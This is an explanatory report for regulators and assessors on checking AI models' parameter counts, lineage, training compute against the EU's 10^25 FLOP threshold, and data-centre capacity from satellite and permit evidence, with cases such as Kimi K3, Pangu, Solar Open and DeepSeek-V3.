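| Speed and price (Erdil, Epoch AI) | Published prices and timed replies | Rough estimate, mainly of active parameters | Unknown for closed models | Profit margins, batch size, precision, number and type of chips |

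## What released weight files reveal about a model's size and origin

Once a developer releases a model's weights, an assessor can count the parameters instead of inferring them. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a DeepLearning.AI article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters. The released model has 104 billion.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 blocks called experts, and each token uses 16 of these blocks. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives 50 billion, which matches the early estimate of the parameters used per token. But every token also passes through shared parts of the model, such as the attention layers. If the experts are equal in size, the published totals imply about 55 billion parameters in the shared parts and 49 billion in the 16 experts, or 104 billion in total. An assessor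 who used the early estimate to calculate training compute would have got less than half the correct figure.

### Reading the files

Developers usually release weights in the safetensors format. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that each file starts with a list of its tables of numbers, giving each table's name, dimensions and number format. An assessor can read these lists over the internet without downloading the rest. For example, in the table that converts tokens into internal numbers, the number of rows is the vocabulary size and the number of columns is the model's width. In Llama 3.1 8B, this table is 128,256 × 4,096, or about 525 million parameters. Adding up all the tables gives the model's total, but the count has to allow for 4-bit files, where two parameters may share one byte.

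The figures below come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, and from descriptions by SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

| Property | Kimi K3 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | Add up all the tables |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | Leave out the experts that a token skips |
| Layers | 93 | Count them in the table names |
| Experts | 896, plus 2 that every token uses | Table names and configuration file |
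| Precision | 4-bit weights | Number format in the file headers |
| Longest input | 1 million tokens | Configuration file |

At 4 bits each, the model's parameters take up about 1,400 GB, too much to fit in the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. The maximum input length is only a setting, so an assessor has to test how well the model uses a text of that length.

The files do not show how many tokens the developer trained the model on, what the text was, how many runs failed or what the work cost. Training changes the values in the tables but not their size, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes up as much space as the same model trained on 1 trillion. An assessor depends on the developer for these facts. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, gives a figure of 15.5 trillion training tokens. If Kimi K3 had been trained on the same number,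 its pre-training would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and 4% more text would have put it over.

Some developers also disclose training details. The download page for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, a South Korean model, lists about 12 trillion training tokens and 2 million hours of chip time. An outsider can check whether these two figures are consistent with each other but can't confirm either from the weights.

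### Testing whether one model came from another

The values in the tables can also show whether a developer started from someone else's model. A layer's hidden units, the small elements that do its calculations, normally start with random numbers, and ordinary training doesn't favour one order of units over another. If two models are trained separately, the fifth unit of one is therefore no more like the fifth unit of the other than like any other unit. If a developer takes an existing model and trains it further, the fifth unit still resembles the fifth unit of the original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models were trained separately.

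The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and checks whether the paired units are in the same order. With ten units, two unrelated models would line up perfectly only once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence that the models are related. The test then combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the chance that separately trained models would match at least this well. The p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88 when Llama 2 was compared with each of four unrelated models, and were too small for the computer to represent when it was compared with each of four models built on it.

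One of those four was Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats the test without changing the model's answers. In the usual design, each unit combines two signals, and shuffling the units has to move both together. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version of the test, which matches units between the two models by each signal separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version also works on models of different designs, but its result only behaves like a p-value and has no mathematical guarantee.

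*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) offers a cheaper way to compare models of different designs. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another costs about $30 in computing, excluding downloads. Spanner missed the link between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by cutting down the larger model and then distilling at length. Zhu and colleagues' second test found it, so an assessor should run more than one test before declaring two models unrelated. Spanner also cannot show which of two related models came first, though release dates often can.

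### Clues from tokenizers and training order

A shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is weak evidence that two models share weights, because a developer can reuse another model's tokenizer and train the rest from scratch. A different tokenizer does not rule out copied weights, since a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the original model.

The internal numbers attached to tokens are more informative. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, take the tokens that two vocabularies share and look for the rotation that best turns one model's numbers into the other's. If the models are related, this rotation leaves the columns almost unchanged or merely reorders them. A score T measures how close it comes, and the p-value is roughly

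(number of columns)! × e^(−T²/2).

The factorial accounts for every possible reordering. With 4,096 columns, two identical tables would score 4,096. A score below about 245 provides no evidence, but a score of 250 gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

All these tests need the weights of both models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can be run on a suspected copy through an API, provided the tester has the original's training data in the order the developer used it. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The test correlates the probability the suspected copy assigns to each training example with the example's place in the order. If the original developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model can show such a correlation only by chance.

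The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 1,000 examples, chance produces correlations of about 0.03, which would hide a true value of 0.01. With a million, chance produces correlations of about 0.001, so a true value of 0.01 is easy to detect. The test also suggests that developers trained Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model popular with researchers, on a different version of the data from the one they named in its documentation.

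| Test | Access needed | Result in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of two models with the same design | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Spanner (Ritch) | Weights of both models | Found 58 of 60 related pairs with 1% false alarms; one miss was probably a labelling error |
| Numbers for shared tokens (Zhang and Goldstein) | Token tables of both models | No errors on a public benchmark |
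| Sampled weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 100–300 MB from a model with 7 billion parameters | Named the right parent for 13 of 13 models; no false alarms in 107 comparisons |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original's ordered training data; token probabilities or answers from the suspected copy | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models |

A test that raises no false alarms in 107 comparisons could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir's database holds 37 base models, so at that rate, checking one new model against all of them would produce about one false match on average. An agency that scans many models should confirm every match with a second test.

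The training-order test is more useful to a developer who suspects copying than to a regulator, because few companies publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one harmless part of its training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying a dense model's layers into a mixture-of-experts model and training the result further.

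The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures how widely the parameters vary in four attention tables in each layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 (average 0.927), while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that an openly upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE, had kept curves like its parent's. In *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers found a line in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

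Huawei's research lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips, using some open-source code under licence and marking it. Reusing code would explain the copyright line without any reuse of weights. Some Chinese developers argued that the spread of the parameters was too crude a measure to show copying. Alibaba had not commented by July 7, and the analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

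The score of 0.927 is less exceptional than it looks, because Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and each curve has only one point per layer. Chen, Shang and Liu later tried the method in a study of more than 110 pairs of models, *Who Built This Model?* (2026). Models with a shared base scored high, but scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. On the benchmark Zhang and Goldstein used, the method found 99.2% of related pairs with 1% false alarms. The evidence against Huawei was therefore strong enough to justify demanding its training records, but not to prove copying.

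A South Korean dispute shows how such records can help. On January 1, 2026, the head of a rival company claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, citing a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters. Upstage was taking part in a government programme that required companies to train models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the company disclosed its training record at a public session the next day. According to Digital Today, the evidence included training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and Upstage's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion.

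LayerNorm parameters rescale a layer's internal numbers, and they tend to be positive and close in size. The accuser compared them using cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of such numbers. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 99% but a correlation of −0.5. *Solar vs GLM*, an analysis posted on GitHub, concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone are not enough to determine whether one model came from another. An assessor should always report how unrelated models score on the same measure.

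### Distillation leaves no inherited weights

None of the weight tests can detect distillation, because the developer trains the new model on the original's answers without copying its weights, and the new model can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent.

Similar answers, which outsiders often cite as evidence of distillation, also occur between models trained on much the same web text. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, the model it was built on, than two unrelated models did. If an assessor finds similar answers but unrelated weights, the cause could be distillation or similar training data.

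Sometimes a model's output identifies it as a rival company's chatbot. This shows that the rival's name was in the model's training data or instructions, but conversations with popular chatbots are common on the web, and a developer can collect them by accident. The developer can also remove this clue by training the model to output a different name.

The company that runs the original model has better evidence. Its account records can show who sent the prompts, how many they sent, how they paid, and whether thousands of accounts were working through the same list of questions. The records can show that someone collected the answers, but not that a developer trained on them. The company also chooses what to disclose about a competitor. A regulator should ask to see the original records and ask the accused developer where its training data came from.

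In July 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. The Decoder's article on the accusation includes neither account records nor a reply from Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee made a similar charge against Chinese developers generally, and added that American firms were helping to supply those developers with training data. If so, American and Chinese models may sometimes resemble each other because their developers bought data from the same suppliers.

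### Responsibility, compute and earlier tests

If a company has renamed someone else's model, it may be unable to answer a regulator's questions about the training data. A regulator who identifies the original model learns which developer holds the records and whether the company told the truth about its own work.

A model's origin can also decide whether it exceeds a compute threshold, because under the EU's guidelines a merged model's total includes the compute used to train the weights that went into it. Suppose two companies start from the same base model, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each train it further with 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a third company averages their weights, the merged model's total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the base once, although the averaging took almost no compute. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate each model's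 share of such a merge if they know the candidates. The developer of Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose narrowing the guidelines' exemption for distillation by counting the original model's compute if the same developer trained it. DeepSeek put the direct development cost of DeepSeek-V3 at less than $6 million, but left out the cost of R1, the stronger model it used as a teacher. Casper and his co-authors would exempt models that others have released for free, because their training costs are often impossible to trace. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero.

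Knowing a model's origin can also reduce the testing needed, but only if the new developer has changed little. If the files are identical, the original model's test results apply under the same settings. If the weights differ, a lineage test can show that the models are related but not which abilities have changed. A regulator that had applied GLM-5.2's cyberattack results to GLM-5.3 would have badly underestimated the newer model.

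## Estimating training compute

A model's training compute does not appear in its weight files or API output, so an assessor comparing the model with a legal threshold must calculate the compute from other figures. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out three methods: counting the operations, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, and working backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the inputs, because the calculation from chips and time usually involves a guess about efficiency.

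### Counting the operations

The formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

To predict a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an internal number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training requires two more calculations of the same size, one to trace the error back through the model's layers and one to work out how each parameter contributed to it. These add four operations, so training takes six per active parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens are counted twice.

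Using total instead of active parameters can make the estimate far too high. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss et al., 2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, so using the total would give a figure about 31 times too high.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones (part of attention), which grows with the length of the text. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives enough detail to calculate the effect. The largest model has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For most of the training, sequences were about 8,000 tokens long, and the comparisons add about 13% at that length. The last 0.3 trillion tokens came in sequences of 512,000 tokens,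 where the comparisons could take eight times as much computation as everything else. If every sequence were one continuous text, the total would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 37% above the formula's estimate. Most texts are shorter, so the actual increase is smaller, but the EU's guidelines allow providers an error of only 30%.

Outsiders can often find the inputs for this method. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of these releases, 37 met the criterion for training data size, but only two met the one for final training compute. Disclosure can also decline over successive releases, as it did for DeepSeek, whose score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24.

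### Chips and time

The second formula is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. The assessor also has to know the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, did not report the format, and the choice of format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

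DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for an outsider to try both methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the chips would have performed

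2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two results match if utilisation was about 33%, which is within Epoch AI's typical range.

This agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but not that they are true. An outsider can count the parameters in the released weights, but only DeepSeek knows the number of tokens and chip-hours. If it had halved both in its report, utilisation would still have come out at 33%. The comparison can catch false figures only when they are inconsistent with each other. For example, if DeepSeek had claimed 1 million chip-hours for the same training, the implied utilisation would have been 92%, far above the usual range.

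Reflection, which released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026, has published figures for both formulas, but they cover different stages of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For reinforcement learning, Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. An assessor can estimate the compute for this stage from the number of attempts by assuming an average number of tokens per attempt and counting eight operations per active parameter for each token (two to generate it and six to train on it). An assessor can also estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, by assuming what fraction of their peak speed they achieved. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations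 a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Assumption | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total with pre-training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens per attempt | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% utilisation | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 20% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it, so utilisation in this stage was probably below Epoch AI's typical 30–50%. An outsider who counted only pre-training would put Beam at a third of the EU's threshold, but the true total could be close to the threshold or above it.

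### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither tokens nor chips, Epoch AI estimates compute from test results. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then reads off the compute that matches the hidden model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. Suppose the curve for one test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(log₁₀C − 25))),

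where C is the training compute. A model that scores 70% would get an estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that scores 72% would get 3.0 × 10²⁵. Near the top of the scale, the same two points matter far more: 95% gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ and 97% gives 5.5 × 10²⁶. A test that is nearly too easy is therefore almost useless for this purpose.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it knew, leaving each model out of the fit when estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven published checks were on models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method estimated more than that for two of them. One was Qwen-2.5 72B, which it estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

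Better model designs can cause larger errors in compute estimates based on benchmark scores. The K2-Horizon team trained two models on the same 22 trillion tokens, one with 32 billion active parameters and one with 4.7 billion. The smaller model used about a seventh of the compute but matched the larger one, or came within a few points of it, on every benchmark. A regulator who estimated compute from these scores would get nearly the same figure for both models.

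DeepSeek's models show the same problem across releases. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new base model roughly matches V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5–10% better on held-out tests. V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion parameters per token, while V4 Pro uses 49 billion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4 Pro could have used less only if DeepSeek had trained it on fewer than 14.7 trillion tokens, which is slightly below the number used for the much older DeepSeek-V3. So V4.1-Flash probably needed less compute than V4 Pro to reach similar or better scores.

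Distillation can further reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Because a model can score highly with little training compute, an estimate from scores is weak evidence that a recent model is over a legal threshold. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they run before answering.

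### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It had searched recent releases from the leading companies, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face. Sorting its table by the main evidence for each model gives this breakdown:

| Main evidence | Models | Examples |
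|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Developer's own compute figure or comparison | 2 | Inflection-2 |
| Chips, training time or cost | 5 | GPT-4, Grok-3 |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
| Benchmark scores combined with hardware details | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Comparison with other models, often with the developer's resources | 10 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

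Epoch AI calls nine of these estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For the three confidence levels in its wider database, it gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. If those levels correspond to these labels, only three of the 33 models (Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3) would still be clearly above the threshold at the low end of their intervals. This test is too strict for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published both inputs, but caution is reasonable for the 24 models with low-precision or speculative estimates. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

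The count is well over a year old. It may also have missed some Chinese models, since Epoch AI acknowledged in an earlier analysis that its coverage of them could be worse. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator should use the list to find candidates for closer study and infer nothing from a model's absence.

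### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai "substantially scaled" the post-training, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). The gains went well beyond cyberattack. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports that the score on the programming test DeepSWE rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, and on SWE-Marathon, another software test, from 19.4% to 42.5%.

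An outsider can estimate how much post-training compute would bring a model to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Business Wire reported that GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, had 40 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 took about the same, all the post-training combined would have to add 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost half as much again, to reach the threshold.

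In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI explains why this kind of case is becoming common. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Now some operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes was its base, scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and using that compute for more pre-training would have changed the score very little.

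A sum of pre-training and post-training compute leaves out the compute developers use to train teacher models, generate synthetic data, and build reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A deployed model's abilities also depend on its scaffold, which adds nothing to its training compute.

Google DeepMind has a stake in this argument because compute thresholds impose duties on the company for its own models. But the gains that CAISI and the Japanese institute measured in GLM-5.3 support the argument, at least for post-training.

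### What belongs in the total

People who accept compute as a measure still disagree about which operations to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training, and not repeated calculations or discarded branches. Casper and colleagues reply that this would let developers move much of a project outside the count. They would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, even if the final version didn't strictly need it. They would exclude only resources that others have released for free and work done solely to reduce risks to society.

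The formula leaves out discarded work, which can be substantial. When training went wrong, the K2-Horizon team rolled the largest model back to an earlier saved copy, in 40 cases by more than 250 steps. If all of these rollbacks had been as deep as the deepest in their phase of training, they would have discarded about 164,000 steps, compared with 450,000 in the finished run. The real figure is probably far lower. Developers' own chip-hour figures can also omit discarded work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for the released model but leaves out discarded runs, retries and experiments.

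One practical argument for the narrower count is that a company may run thousands of small experiments that inform several models, and nobody can say exactly how much of each experiment's compute belongs to each model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, and propose an itemised report in which the developer justifies every estimate and exemption. A regulator could then recalculate the total under its own rules.

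Synthetic data raises a similar dispute. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens came from other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the generating model had 30 billion of them, the data would have cost

2 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP,

a quarter of the amount that the formula gives for training. The K2-Horizon team published its pre-training data, and the EU's guidelines exempt the generation of publicly accessible data. A company that made the same data and kept it secret would have to count the 6 × 10²³, although the two models would be equally capable.

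The final data set may also account for only part of the compute used to develop it. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that the final version of one synthetic data set took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 chip-hours. The rest went on development, and neither figure includes 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data set's developers know how many tokens Gemini produced but cannot know how much compute it used, because Google has not published the model's size.

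For a distilled model, a full count would include the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce its outputs. If a developer uses one teacher for ten students, dividing the teacher's training compute among them would let the developer lower each model's total by making more students. Counting the teacher's training in full for every student removes that incentive, but a developer could reasonably object that the same training is counted ten times, so the totals add up to more compute than it used.

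### The case for keeping thresholds

Epoch AI and its co-authors still see a role for compute in regulation. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The group also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in models trained with the most compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve closer examination, and tests can then establish what those models can do.

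Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and propose changes. They would count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For distilled models, they would allow for distillation having reduced training compute by up to a factor of ten, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might count as if it had used 2 × 10²⁵. They would also consider the compute a model uses to answer, since increasing it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can often replace a hundredfold increase in training compute.

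The 15% rule looks out of date. Pistillo and Villalobos based it on evidence that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, OpenAI gained 29 points on GPQA Diamond with training that used less than 10% of the original compute, and the rule would not have counted that training. The allowance for distillation is more useful in principle, but an outsider often cannot tell whether a developer used a teacher model.

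A fixed threshold will also cover more models every year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of them or raise the threshold. Raising it would reduce the work but exclude more models whose abilities come from post-training, and the European Commission could then cover those models only by designating them for their capabilities.

An auditor can check training compute afterwards only if the developer opens its records. Without them, an outside assessor can still look for physical evidence, because a very large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and enough electricity to run them, all of which are harder to hide than a token count.

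## Tracking chips, data centres and spending

If an assessor can estimate how much power a data centre supplies to its computers, they can work out roughly how many chips it holds, and then the most computation it could have done in a given time. This sets an upper limit on what a developer could have trained there.

### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. It finds candidate sites in news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse, but it also has cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are blurry but frequent, so an assessor can use them to date when the land was cleared and the roofs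 were finished. To count fans, an assessor has to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Video and thermal images from drones can help show which equipment a site has and when it starts running.

The cooling equipment is the best visible clue to power, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove

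144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the IT power (the power for the computing hardware alone) is a little lower than the cooling capacity. For large cloud companies, Epoch AI assumes that the whole site needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak, which puts the Omaha building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW.

Building and air-quality permits provide a separate check. Companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have much less. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

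An assessor should therefore collect several estimates for each site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A single method can produce a large error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of chips.

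Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In most of Epoch's checks, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of a figure from another source. But its researchers had tuned the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, with 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI used a stock-market filing by the owner, SpaceXAI, to infer at least 830 MW for the AI servers, then multiplied by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the power turbines were lower, at about 850 MW and 900 MW. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle, a site that Amazon and Anthropic share, had moved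 ahead with 1,037 MW. With an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, Colossus 2 could have between 676 and 1,324 MW, so it may still be the larger site.

### From megawatts to operations

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 150 MW. The chips themselves use 70 MW, and the rest goes to other parts of the servers and the network. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At a slightly lower 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run

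100,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the formula for chips and time gives

71,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. Analysts usually convert other types into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The table applies the ratios from two real sites to the same 100 MW, assuming they also hold for 16-bit arithmetic.

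| Chips | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at its Horinger site | 48,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia H100 | 71,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| The newer mix at Colossus 2 | 118,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI thinks most leading developers now use, would double all three results if utilisation stayed the same. The conversion also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, a megawatt at the record sites provides about 40% more computing each year, so an assessor who applied a two-year-old ratio to a new site would estimate about half its true computing capacity.

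All these results are more than ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A 100 MW site full of H100s could reach the threshold in less than five days, and a 5.2 MW site, with about 3,700 chips, could reach it in 90 days. The upper bound will therefore nearly always show that a large developer could have crossed the threshold, which does not help a regulator decide whether it did. The bound is more useful for ruling out large training runs. A developer with access to only 1 MW of H100s for 90 days could not have trained a model with much more than 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

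### Who used the chips, and for what

A data centre's power capacity does not show who used it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user, so an assessor who assumed the owner used it would credit the wrong developer with more than a million H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Contracts between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret, and several customers can share one building.

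A developer can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train several models at once. If it used a third of the 100 MW site in the example for one training run and the rest for its customers, the run would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From outside, the site's fans would look much the same as if the whole site were training one model.

A developer can also use more than one site, as Meta does with Prometheus. To get a true upper bound, the assessor has to add up every site the developer owns or rents, even if it is unclear whether the network between them is fast enough for a single run.

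Some developers rent most or all of their computers, so an assessor has no building to look for and has to start from what they spend. The Chinese company MiniMax does all its research on rented cloud computers, and Z.ai appears to rent most of the computers it uses.
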